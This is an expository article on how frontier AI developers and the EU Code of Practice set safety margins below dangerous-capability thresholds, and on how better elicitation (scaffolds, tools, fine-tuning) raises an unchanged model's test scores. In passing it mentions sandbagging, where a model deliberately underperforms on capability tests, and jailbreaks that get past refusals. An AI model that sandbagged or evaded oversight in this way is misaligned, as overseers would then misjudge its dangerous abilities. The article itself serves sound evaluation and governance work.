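# Safety margins below dangerous-capability thresholds as elicitation improves

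## Why a capability test needs a safety margin

When a developer tests an AI model for dangerous abilities, the safety margin is the gap between the test result at which the developer acts and the level of ability it treats as dangerous. Companies that build the most advanced models, known as frontier models, test them for skills such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Many of these companies have published what they will do when a model acquires such a skill. They try to act somewhat earlier, because a test can miss some of a model's abilities and because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after it has been tested.

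### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which a developer says it needs stronger safeguards. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, surveyed the published policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve set such thresholds, most often for biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

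OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High when it can give a novice, meaning anyone with a basic technical background in the field, enough help to create a known biological or chemical threat. The help must go meaningfully beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. In cybersecurity, a model equipped with tools reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems with no human involved. A model also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from a single high-level instruction.

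OpenAI commits not to deploy a model at High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, and to tighten security while the model is still in development. At Critical, the safeguards must already work during development, and OpenAI commits to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. In August 2026, OpenAI reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model called Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra met it, the company's first such finding at that level. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI is rewriting the framework, so the wording of these thresholds may change soon.

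A developer could in principle use a trigger other than capability, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares capability thresholds with two alternatives. A risk threshold directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm, as US aviation rules do when they allow a catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion flight-hours. A compute threshold is based on the number of calculations used to train a model, which is easy to count but a poor indicator of danger. Capability is a better indicator of risk than compute, and evaluators can measure it more reliably than they can estimate risk, so the paper recommends using capability as the main trigger for now and using risk estimates to help set the threshold.

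*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) uses an example to show how a threshold is defined. A decision-maker worries that AI could let software developers with no security training attack the power plants or water systems that employ them. These insiders can already program and know the network, so neither skill is worth testing. They lack the ability to move from one machine to another inside the network while running malicious code. The threshold is therefore the point at which a model can write code that does this and, with high probability, escapes standard security software. Gekker and colleagues advise testing both at that level and within a certain margin of it, so that the evaluator can see when a model is approaching the threshold.

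### Elicitation

The ability a test measures depends on how hard the tester tries to draw it out of the model, whereas a developer can simply count compute. Elicitation is everything done to get a model's best performance on a test, such as prompting, tools, more computing time or further training.

A buffer overflow is a programming error that lets an attacker write data past the end of the memory set aside for it. The benchmark CyberSecEval 2 tests whether a model can exploit such errors. With a bare prompt, the tester shows the model some faulty code and asks for an input that triggers the error, and the model has to work out what the program will do without running it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) recount in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from before 2025, at first exploited 5% of the errors.

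The next step is to give the model a scaffold, which is software that lets it use tools, keep notes and work in many steps. For a task like this one, the scaffold might let the model run the program, see what went wrong and correct its input. With a new scaffold from the Naptime project, the same GPT-4 Turbo exploited 71% of the flaws in a single attempt at each.

The tester can then allow many attempts, which raised the figure to 100%. Repeated attempts are a fair test of danger only if an attacker can tell which ones succeeded. A working exploit is usually obvious immediately, but someone with ten candidate laboratory protocols may need weeks of lab work to learn which are any good, so ten attempts are much less useful to them.

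The last step is fine-tuning, a comparatively small amount of extra training, for instance on worked examples of successful exploits. The Naptime results did not involve fine-tuning, and it could not have improved them because the score was already at the benchmark's maximum, though it might raise the score on a harder benchmark. Fine-tuning alters the model slightly, but anyone with the right access can do it at a tiny fraction of the cost of the original training, so it counts, like the scaffold and the tools, as what researchers call a post-training enhancement. Testers also use it to produce a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training, so that they don't mistake a refusal for inability.

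The rise from 5% to 100% happened without anyone retraining GPT-4 Turbo, although the model is old and the rise is extreme. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report on AI models, reasonably concludes that a claim about a model's capability describes only a testing configuration unless it explains the elicitation behind it. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI now reflects the same concern. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Code requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and to match the means of the people likely to misuse the model.

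### Why a test result is a lower bound

A tester who tries several methods reports the best score that any of them achieved. If a further method does better, the record goes up. If it does worse, the tester discards it and the record stands: once GPT-4 Turbo has exploited 71% of the flaws, a clumsy prompt that manages 40% takes nothing away from the demonstration. Written out, with s(e) for the score that method e achieves, the result after n methods is

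R = max{ s(e₁), s(e₂), …, s(eₙ) },

and adding a method to the list can raise R or leave it alone. Leaving aside errors in the scoring, R is therefore a lower bound on ability.

Let R be the model's score on the test, and B the score it would reach with the best possible elicitation method, including any not yet invented. The elicitation gap, G = B − R, is zero or more, and the tester does not know its size.

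Suppose experts judge that a score of 70% on some test corresponds to the capability threshold, T. The developer decides to act at a lower score, 50%, which is the alert threshold, A. The safety margin is T − A, here 20 percentage points. A model that scores 45% does not trigger an alert. If the elicitation gap, G, is 15 points, the best method would raise the model's score to 60%, and the developer was right to carry on. If G is 30 points, the best method would raise it to 75%, so the model was already over the capability threshold when it passed the test. In general, a result below the alert threshold rules out a dangerous model only when G is no larger than T − A.

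Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses the term "alert threshold" and calls the margin a "safety buffer"; other companies use other names or leave the margin implicit. The subtraction is harder in practice than in the example because the capability threshold is usually a written description involving novices or hardened systems, while the alert threshold is a score, so someone has to translate the description into a score. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes a common way to do this: treating human experts' performance on the same test as the danger point.

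OpenAI acknowledges in its framework that any one-time elicitation gives a lower bound on what may emerge in real use. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* responds that the purpose of testing is to set an upper bound on capabilities. Barnett and Thiergart argue that testing cannot do this at all under present methods, since there is no principled way to tell whether a tester has elicited a model's full capabilities. Their logic is sound, because a margin turns a lower bound into an upper bound only by adding an assumption about the size of the gap between measured and actual capabilities. The upper bound is therefore only as reliable as that assumption.

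For misuse, however, the assumption only has to cover what actual attackers could achieve, not every conceivable method. Barnett and Thiergart accept that testing can in principle establish this if the testers are better at elicitation than the attackers. A company may well outdo an amateur, particularly if it can fine-tune the model and the amateur cannot. It has less reason to think that it can outdo a state, and if the model's weights leak, attackers have the same access to the model as the testers. Outperforming attackers at elicitation also doesn't address risks from a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human tester had managed to bring out. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), on the governance of offensive AI, makes the more modest request that developers publish each result as a lower bound, together with the elicitation conditions, so that others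 can judge what the test left out.

### What the margin has to absorb

Better elicitation and further training can both move a model from the alert threshold to the capability threshold. The margin between the two thresholds has to allow for both, as well as for measurement error.

A capability test needs a safety margin partly because models keep training between tests. A model that was safe in March may have had three more months of training by the next test in June. Google DeepMind designs its alert thresholds to flag when a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. The first version of its framework, announced two years earlier (Google DeepMind, 2024), already promised tests frequent enough to give notice. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways this can fail. The gap between the warning sign and the dangerous ability may be smaller than expected, so a model crosses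 it between tests. Or the two may appear together, in which case testing more often does not help.

The margin must also cover better elicitation of a model that has not changed. Some outsiders can already get more out of the model on the day of the test, because they know tricks that the testers did not try or are willing to spend more effort. Elicitation also improves later. Frontier Model Forum says that methods often improve quickly in the months after a model's release, so a model may fail a test with today's tools and pass it with later ones. It suggests leaving room for such improvement or treating a result as valid for a limited time. Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, also makes a model score below its ability. If testers cannot overcome it, OpenAI proposes using a conservative upper estimate of what the model would have scored without it.

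Capability tests have measurement error, as tests in other fields do. If a model solves 18 of 40 tasks, its score is 45%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 60%, so its true success rate could be well above an alert threshold of 50%. If it solves 180 of 400, the interval shrinks to about 5 points either way. Adding tasks does not fix other errors. Gekker and colleagues describe a model that saw the test problem in its training data and writes out the solution from memory, so a test meant to measure its ability to find flaws measures recall instead and overstates that ability. A test that poorly represents the real task can overstate or understate ability.

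The same margin has to cover further training, better elicitation and measurement error. If three months of training might add 10 points before the next test, a 20-point margin leaves 10 for new elicitation methods and error combined. Testing more often reduces the allowance needed for training, and adding tasks reduces sampling error. Trying harder at elicitation during testing narrows the gap between the test score and what current methods can achieve, but does little about methods that nobody has invented yet. Once a developer finishes a model and releases it, training no longer uses up the margin, but elicitation can keep improving for as long as people have access to the model.

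A wider margin makes a developer act on more models that were never dangerous. Gekker and colleagues warn that overly strict tests restrict useful models and may have lost their credibility by the time a real danger appears. They weigh this against missing a dangerous ability, which could be far worse given the harms in question.

### The margin and the safeguards

The safety margin concerns whether a model has reached a dangerous-capability threshold. It is separate from the strength of the safeguards, which matter most once the model has reached one. Safeguards are the measures that stop people from using a dangerous ability, or a model from exercising it: training the model to refuse certain requests, classifiers (smaller programs that screen its inputs and outputs), monitoring, and security around the model's weights. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers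 of safeguards, so that if one fails, another may still prevent or limit the harm.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, since replaced, explicitly separated two routes to deployment. Anthropic could deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough below the thresholds. It could also deploy a model that had passed a threshold, provided that it had put the stronger safeguards in place and checked that the model did not need stronger ones still. The first route depends on the safety margin, regardless of how well the model refuses. Once a model has passed a threshold, the margin below that threshold is no longer relevant, and deployment depends on the safeguards.

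Safety margins and safeguards also fail in different ways. A new scaffold that makes a model better at finding software flaws reduces the margin, even if every safeguard still works. A jailbreak, meaning a prompt that gets round a model's refusals, defeats a safeguard but leaves the model's underlying ability unchanged. Testers can confuse the two by running a capability test on the public version of a model, where refusals lower the score and make the margin look wide. Much of that apparent margin quickly disappears when someone finds a jailbreak.

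## How safety frameworks express the margin

Companies have stated the distance between the alert threshold and the capability threshold in training compute, test scores, months, and phrases such as "marginally earlier". A margin stated in training compute, for example, does not convert easily into an allowance for a new scaffold. The choice of measure also affects whether anyone outside the company can tell how much of the margin is left.

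### A ratio of training compute

Anthropic (2023) set a numerical margin in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with stricter safeguards than the one below. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2 and planned tests to detect when a later model was approaching ASL-3. It aimed for these tests to trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute needed to reach ASL-3, and planned to repeat them after every fourfold increase in effective compute.

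Anthropic defined effective compute as roughly the training compute that a model would have needed if training techniques had not improved. Suppose a company doubles the number of calculations in a training run and also finds an algorithm that gets the same result from half as many. Its effective compute has grown fourfold, so a new test is due. Anthropic proposed tracking effective compute by watching how a model's capabilities scale, for example through its error in predicting text it has not seen.

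The margin had to be larger than the interval between tests. If the alert threshold is at an effective compute of C, the capability threshold is at 6C. A model tested just below C does not trigger the alert, and Anthropic next tests it just below 4C. By then the model is well past the alert threshold but still below the capability threshold, with a factor of 6/4 = 1.5 to spare. Anthropic wanted this remaining margin so that training could safely continue during the evaluations, which take time because they may involve fine-tuning.

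In this worst case, training uses up a factor of four of the sixfold margin, or 77% on a logarithmic scale, before anyone sees a warning. The remaining factor of 1.5 has to cover training during the test and any ability the testers failed to elicit. Anthropic also planned a test every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools, but it reserved none of the margin for them. Whether the margin is wide enough depends on how much extra compute would produce the same gain as such an improvement. Anthropic expected that higher levels might need tests at every doubling, or a larger buffer to allow for the pace of new elicitation techniques.

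The definition of ASL-3 included a separate allowance for elicitation. A model counted as ASL-3 if it could do something dangerous either immediately or after post-training work costing less than 1% of its total training cost. If a model cost $100 million to train, anything that less than $1 million of fine-tuning and scaffolding could draw out counted as the model's ability. Anthropic noted that fine-tuning on that budget would almost certainly undo refusal training, so refusals did not affect a model's level. The 1% allowance covered only the best techniques Anthropic knew of at the time, so the sixfold buffer had to cover techniques invented later.

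### A score on a set of tasks

Testers cannot directly observe a factor of six in compute, so Anthropic also had to choose a test result that would count as a warning. It published the most detail about its autonomy test, which measured simpler precursors of the ability to survive and replicate in the real world without human help. Anthropic listed five placeholder tasks, including planting a hidden behaviour in an open-source language model, exploiting a flawed web server, and adding a feature to web software. Each task would take an expert in the relevant field about two to eight hours.

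A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries. Anthropic reasoned that someone could probably raise a 10% success rate much higher without much difficulty. It set the warning threshold at passing at least half the tasks, a level it described as conservative and chose to implement the safety buffer.

The once-in-ten rule makes the test much more sensitive than the 50% figure suggests. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of passing a task is

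P = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰.

The chance of a pass is 65% at p = 10% and about half at p = 7%. A model that fails about fourteen attempts in fifteen would therefore be near the alert threshold, although few people would call it competent at the tasks.

With only five tasks, however, the test is noisy. It takes three passes to trigger the alarm, and a model with a 10% success rate on every task would fall short about 23% of the time, even though Anthropic regarded that success rate as a sign that much better performance was within easy reach. Anthropic expected to change the tasks and add variety before using the test in earnest.

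The test's budget also allowed for elicitation. Each attempt could cost up to about $1,000 in computing, roughly the price of a human expert for eight hours, and testers were to raise the limit to account for any known optimisation they had not yet implemented. For instance, if a published technique achieved the same results at half the cost and the testers had not built it, they might allow $2,000. This corrected for known methods missing from the test, but not for methods that nobody knew about. Anthropic added that the model should be trained in general computer use and in helpfulness, so that it would not refuse, and that a person should read the transcripts, because a model that kept getting stuck in a loop, for example, might have a faulty scaffold.

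It is less clear what level of capability the alarm was set below. In the main text, Anthropic defined the dangerous level of autonomy as a "50% aggregate success rate" on the same tasks. If that means half of all attempts, the margin is wide, because the alarm would sound at a success rate of around 7%. If it means half of the tasks under the once-in-ten rule, the alarm and the dangerous level are set at the same point, and the only margin comes from the tasks being easier than real autonomous replication.

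On either reading, Anthropic did not show that the test score corresponded to a factor of six in effective compute. It would have needed to run the tasks on a series of models and find how much compute separated a model at the alert threshold from one at the capability threshold. Nobody had trained a model at the capability threshold, so Anthropic would have had to extrapolate the upper end of the range. The policy also allowed for new tests if the existing ones turned out to have a buffer much larger than 6x, which assumes someone could measure the buffer. In practice, the factor of six was a design goal, and the 50% score was a judgement about how to meet it.

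### Months and "surprising advances"

By May 2025, version 2.2 of the same policy had kept the fourfold increase in effective compute as a trigger for testing but no longer gave the margin as a multiple. It required a full assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo such an assessment, meaning either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and other elicitation methods. Anthropic counted elicitation in months because it had no metric for the effect of these methods.

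The definition of effective compute also changed. Anthropic now planned to measure it on a mixture of data relevant to the thresholds, such as coding and science. If a model improved at coding as much as it would have with four times the training compute, its effective compute had increased fourfold. This ties the measure more closely to the dangerous abilities, but the result also depends on which data are chosen and how each kind is weighted. Anthropic called the method an open research question and said it might switch to a different metric.

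To pass the full assessment, a model had to be unlikely to reach any capability threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". An enhancement was "widely accessible" if a moderately resourced group could use it without much custom infrastructure or confidential information. Anthropic said it included headroom because someone might modify the model through Anthropic's fine-tuning products, or steal it in the months after testing and improve it. It did not say how large this headroom was and acknowledged that such effects were very difficult to estimate.

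The 2025 wording addresses elicitation much more directly than the 2023 buffer did. It is not obvious how a factor of six in compute applies to a stolen model that somebody has equipped with better tools, whereas the 2025 test is about what that person could plausibly achieve. However, the test depends on what counts as surprising. If a model is 25 points short of the capability threshold and assessors expect better elicitation to add 10 or 15, they will conclude that it is safely below. If a new scaffold then adds 30 points, the model is over the threshold, but the original conclusion was still correct as worded because the advance was surprising.

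A written forecast would limit this excuse. Version 2.2 asked for informal forecasts of how much widely available elicitation techniques might improve and how the model would perform on the same tasks in the next round of testing. If the assessors write down "10 to 15 points", others can later check whether they were wrong, and the next margin can reflect any error. "Unlikely absent surprising advances" gives no number to check. Whether GPT-4 Turbo's jump with the Naptime scaffold would have counted as surprising also depends on what someone had predicted.

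Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also left the margin for models near a threshold to one employee's judgement. If a model was just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy, could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase. Some limit was necessary because a fourfold increase would take such a model past the threshold, but Anthropic made it optional and did not specify how close a model had to be for it to apply.

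The margin was more concrete for AI research. One capability threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and a higher one was a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. Anthropic considered it sufficient to show that a model had not reached an earlier checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take two to eight hours. The margin is the difference between doing a day's task and doing a whole job. It is not a single number, but people outside the company can understand it and test whether a model has reached the lower end.

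### The next assessment as a unit

Google DeepMind ties its alert thresholds to the timing of its next full assessment. In version 3.1 of its framework, from April 2026, it describes them as "marginally earlier" than its capability thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels.

The tests behind these thresholds, called early warning evaluations, each measure how close a model is to a threshold in a particular threat scenario, such as helping a poorly resourced group with a chemical weapon. Google DeepMind tries to include scaffolding and extra computing power so that the results also reflect the systems others are likely to build with the model. An alert threshold can draw on expert assessments and other information as well as these results, so it need not be a score.

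If capability rises at a rate r and the next assessment is a time t away, the margin must be at least r × t. A model that gains 3 points a month on some test, with four months until its next assessment, would need a margin of at least 12 points. Google DeepMind publishes neither r nor t. The interval isn't fixed, because it does a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model and repeats it for a later version if that version is materially more capable in a way that could undermine the case for its safety.

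This rule suits a margin against further training, which produces a new version. It is less suited to elicitation, which can improve while the version stays the same. Google DeepMind monitors models after release, reviews outside evaluations, and may run early warning evaluations more often if progress is fast. But a better scaffold for an existing model does not automatically start a new assessment, whereas six months of accumulated elicitation did under Anthropic's 2025 policy.

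Google DeepMind also varies how conservative it is by type of risk. For misuse, it assumes that others may put far more effort into eliciting a model's abilities than its own assessors do, so its evaluations have to allow for that. It does not expect outsiders to work much harder than its own staff at using models for AI research, so for the research thresholds it can also look at how much its models are speeding up its own work. This is a good argument for a smaller margin for better elicitation by outsiders, although Google DeepMind's own researchers may find better methods after an assessment.

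Version 3.1 introduced Tracked Capability Levels, capability thresholds for less serious harm. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model reaches the tracked level when it helps actors with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks causing "significant but not severe harm". It reaches the critical level when that help adds expected harm on a severe scale. A model is likely to pass the tracked level first, which gives Google DeepMind some warning. But the company does not say how much capability lies between the two levels, so the tracked level is not the safety buffer. Early warning evaluations measure how close a model is to the tracked level, but that level has no alert threshold of its own.

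The other tracked level concerns a model's ability to understand its situation and get around basic oversight. A model reaches it when Google DeepMind "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control" without further safeguards. The capability threshold itself allows for uncertainty, since it can apply without the company showing that the model could undermine control.

### Acting when danger cannot be ruled out

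OpenAI's recent experience with Astra shows how a judgement of this kind can serve as an alert threshold. The company defines its High and Critical levels in words rather than scores. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the general test for Critical is whether a model could open unprecedented routes to severe harm. AI Lab Watch notes that the framework does not detail the capability evaluations, so readers cannot tell from it how many points separate a given test result from either level.

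On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which was still in development. OpenAI based this conclusion on internal evaluations from the previous few days and on expert assessments, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra was confirmed to meet the threshold at the start of September.

With R again for the test result and T for the capability threshold, let Ĝ be the largest elicitation gap that the assessors consider plausible. They cannot rule out danger once

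R + Ĝ ≥ T,

which is the same as saying that the alert threshold is T − Ĝ. The safety margin is then exactly as wide as the assessors' uncertainty. This is a sensible way to set it, because the margin grows when a test is poor and shrinks when the evidence improves. It has a weakness in that overconfident assessors will choose a small Ĝ and so get a small margin, without any fixed number to prevent them. When the assessment combines several tests with expert opinion, nobody may ever write Ĝ down.

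Astra also shows how little warning such a margin may give. OpenAI went from being unable to rule out the Critical level to confirming it in less than four weeks. Some of that time was probably spent better measuring an ability the model already had, so the interval can't be taken as the time Astra took to cross the margin. But it is much shorter than the three or six months Anthropic allowed for elicitation to improve between tests.

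### The margin in the EU Code

Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, companies agree to include a safety margin and explain it. Independent experts prepared the Code as a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the margin requirement and applies to the few companies with the most advanced models.

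Under Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company normally defines measurable tiers of model capability for each systemic risk, the AI Act's term for a large-scale danger. At least one of these tiers is one the model has not reached. The tiers resemble capability thresholds. The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin", and must not proceed with the model if it isn't. It must also take measures before proceeding if it can reasonably foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable.

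The margin must be appropriate for the risk and allow for limitations, changes and uncertainties. The chapter's examples include "capability improvements after the time of assessment", which would cover further training and later enhancements, and "under-elicitation of model evaluations", meaning that testers did not draw out ability they could have. Future of Life Institute summarises the Code's elicitation rules as matching a model's expected use and the means of likely attackers. These rules can reduce under-elicitation but not later improvements.

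The chapter also mentions the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". Suppose a company retested its last four models with newer scaffolds six months after release, and they scored 5, 8, 10 and 20 points higher. Those underestimates would give the company some evidence for the size of its next margin, and it would find an allowance of 3 points hard to justify. Four models are a small sample, though, and the next gain could be larger than any of the previous ones.

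Future of Life Institute's text is broader than the company policies in that the margin must also allow for people circumventing, disabling or subverting safeguards. The Code therefore applies its margin to the overall decision about risk, whereas the safety margin in a capability test covers only the distance to a threshold. A company that reports one combined margin could be relying mainly on its safeguards, with very little room left for better elicitation. Readers would need to see the two allowances separately to judge whether the capability margin is adequate.

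The chapter sets neither a number nor a unit for the margin. This flexibility is useful because companies use different tests for very different risks, and a factor of six in compute would mean little for a test of manipulation. But the glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. That definition gives a company little guidance when there is no established practice for sizing a margin.

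A company can also adopt the Code's language without solving the problem. METR (2025) has published a template safety framework that draws mainly on the chapter, with example wording and placeholder sections. METR says it does not believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels. A company that uses it still has to justify its margin for a particular model.

That justification goes into a report on the model for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these companies. The report must detail the safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which the case for the model's safety would no longer hold. Companies must also estimate, as a range of dates or a probability distribution, when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their existing models has reached. They therefore give a forecast in calendar time as well as a margin in whatever unit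 they have chosen.

### What an outsider could check

A published margin is more useful if people outside the company can check whether it was real, and some units make this much easier than others.

| Unit | Document | What it states | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute | Anthropic, 2023 | A 6x buffer, with tests every 4x | Very little without internal training data |
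| Test score | Anthropic, 2023 | Alarm at half the tasks, with one success in ten tries for a pass | The score, given the tasks and suitable access to the model |
| Calendar time | Anthropic, 2025 | A full assessment after six months of elicitation progress | The dates of assessments, if published |
| Time to next assessment | Google DeepMind, 2026 | Alert thresholds "marginally earlier" than critical levels | Whether an assessment accompanied a release |
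| Judgement | OpenAI, 2026 | Critical capability that the company "cannot rule out" | Whether later evidence supported the judgement |
| The company's choice | Future of Life Institute, text of the EU Code | An "appropriate" margin, with a justification | The full justification for the AI Office, a summary at most for the public |

An outsider could verify hardly any of a margin expressed in effective compute, although this measure looks the most precise. The estimate depends on training records and on how a company's earlier models scaled, which are commercially sensitive. Even the company cannot know beforehand where the capability threshold lies on this scale. It could publish the figures afterwards. If the alarm was triggered at one level of effective compute and a later model crossed the threshold at only three times that level, the figures would show that the buffer was half as large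 as intended. This would help set the next margin, but the warning for that model would have come too late.

Calendar time is easy to check but is a poor measure of capability. Anyone can see whether six months have passed between two published assessments, but the dates don't show whether elicitation has not improved in that time or a new scaffold used up the whole margin in the first week.

Of the ways to express the margin, a test score is the closest to reproducible. Another laboratory could repeat Anthropic's 2023 autonomy test if it had the tasks, the scoring rule and the budget. Ten attempts at each of five tasks, with a limit of $1,000 per attempt, would cost at most $50,000 in computing. A higher score than Anthropic's would show directly that its testers had missed something. A lower score would be better evidence about the other laboratory's methods than about the model.

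Two practical problems limit this kind of check. Published tasks can end up in a model's training data. Anthropic planned to replace any tasks that a model had memorised, but replacing them makes results from different years harder to compare. Outsiders also need access to a helpful-only model. The EU chapter requires companies to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. According to the Future of Life Institute's text, a company normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

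An outsider who reproduces a score still can't verify the margin without knowing why a particular score corresponds to danger. In the 2023 autonomy test, the 50% alarm was public, but the reasoning that connected it to the sixfold buffer was not. The EU's model reports could give regulators that reasoning. The AI Office receives them with only the redactions that national security law requires, usually by the time the model goes on the market. The public gets a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risks, and companies may remove commercially sensitive information from it.

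When a company expresses its margin as a judgement, outsiders have to rely on the company's record, which is informative only if the company makes predictions that can turn out wrong. The forecasts in Anthropic's 2025 policy and the EU Code could be such predictions if companies attached probabilities and published them. Suppose a company repeatedly gives a 5% chance that better elicitation will move a model over a threshold before the next assessment. If the company is well calibrated, that should happen in about one assessment out of twenty. At two assessments a year, collecting twenty results would take ten years, so outsiders would learn only slowly whether 5% had been too low.

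## How much elicitation raises the results of an unchanged model

Since 2023, researchers have measured how much an unchanged model's test results improve with better elicitation. The gains range from zero to most of a test's scale, depending on the task and on how good the first attempt at elicitation was. A company that has to forecast such gains can start from these measurements.

### Compute-equivalent gain

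Suppose a better prompt adds 10 points on a maths test and a web browser adds 5 points on a test of factual knowledge. The scores alone don't show which improvement is larger, because 5 points may be harder to gain on one test than 10 on the other. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore expressed such gains as equivalent increases in training compute.

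The calculation starts with a model trained with an amount of compute C, which scores p on some test. With the enhancement, the same model scores p*. The researcher then estimates C′, the compute needed to train a model that scores p* without the enhancement. The compute-equivalent gain is

CEG = C′ / C.

If the enhanced model does as well as an ordinary model trained with five times the compute, the gain is 5.

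Estimating C′ properly requires a series of similar models of different sizes. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, so they searched published results for cases where a small model with an enhancement outperformed a larger model without it. For example, Google trained two versions of its PaLM model on the same amount of text, one with about nine times the parameters, and so about nine times the compute, of the other. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason step by step, raised the smaller version's score on two sets of maths problems by more than switching to the larger version did, which gives a gain of about 9.

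Toolformer is a small model that its developers fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. It beat GPT-3 on maths and factual questions, although GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train. The two models came from different developers, so some of that twentyfold difference may have nothing to do with tools.

The survey sorted enhancements into five kinds. The table gives an example of each, with the one-time compute it required as a share of the original training compute, and the model's new running cost as a multiple of its previous running cost.

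| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | Over 20 on maths and factual questions, none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Chain of thought | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | An agent that searches through possible actions | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | 80 times |
| Choosing between solutions | A second model that rates 100 candidate answers | Over 26 on a maths benchmark | 0.05% | 200 times |
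| Better data | Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 in science, over 67 in maths | 10% | Unchanged |

Most of the enhancements had a gain above 5 and some had a gain above 20, so several each exceeded the sixfold buffer in Anthropic's 2023 policy. Fine-tuning usually used less than 1% of the original training compute and sometimes less than 0.01%. GPT-4 cost about $50 million to train by the survey's figure, so 1% would be about $500,000 and 0.01% about $5,000, not counting labour. Higher running costs matter much less to someone who needs a single working exploit than to a company that serves millions of users.

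These numbers are easy to overinterpret. The largest in the survey is a gain of more than 3,900 from training a model to follow instructions, but that was on a test of following instructions, and the same training produced no gain on many other language tests. The measure cannot be applied to some scaffolds, such as those that let a model operate laboratory equipment, because a bare language model cannot do this at all and no amount of extra compute would give it a comparable score. Any competent tester also now lets a model reason step by step, so today's test results already include the gain from chain of thought, and it would not reduce the margin again.

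### Early agents and a first forecast

METR (2024) measured the effect of enhancements on agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks by themselves. It assembled 195 fairly easy tasks that it had not used in developing its agents, such as building a simple web server, repairing a broken one and solving two beginner hacking challenges. Each agent could read and write up to 500,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) per task.

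The raw version of GPT-4 succeeded at 5% of the tasks with a basic scaffold that only let it run commands and Python code. The version OpenAI released in June 2023 reached 30% with the same scaffold. OpenAI's fine-tuning therefore raised the success rate about as much as switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 did for METR's best agent.

METR then kept the June version fixed and worked on the scaffold. It added tools for browsing and editing files. It also added a reward model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, to pick the best of eight proposed actions at every step. The success rate rose from 30% to 38%, which was not a statistically significant increase. METR tentatively concluded that it is not easy to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has competently fine-tuned it to act as an agent.

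METR's experiment is weaker evidence for a small elicitation gap than it first appears. Each of the two success rates has an error of about 6 percentage points either way, so if the errors were independent, the true gain could be anywhere from zero to about 16 points. METR also tried only a few techniques, could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's limited public service, and expected that substantial improvement was still possible. The results are nonetheless a strong reason to test a model only after training it to follow instructions. They also show that testers can easily underestimate a model by accident, since two popular open-source agents did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model.

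A company setting a margin needs to know how such gains will accumulate after the test. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Lifland, Becker and simeon_c (2024) tried to extend the survey's figures into a trend over time. Their estimates were very rough, as they guessed many of the parameters and relied on an "average task" that they admitted was ill-defined. They mainly concluded that the data were insufficient and that experiments were needed.

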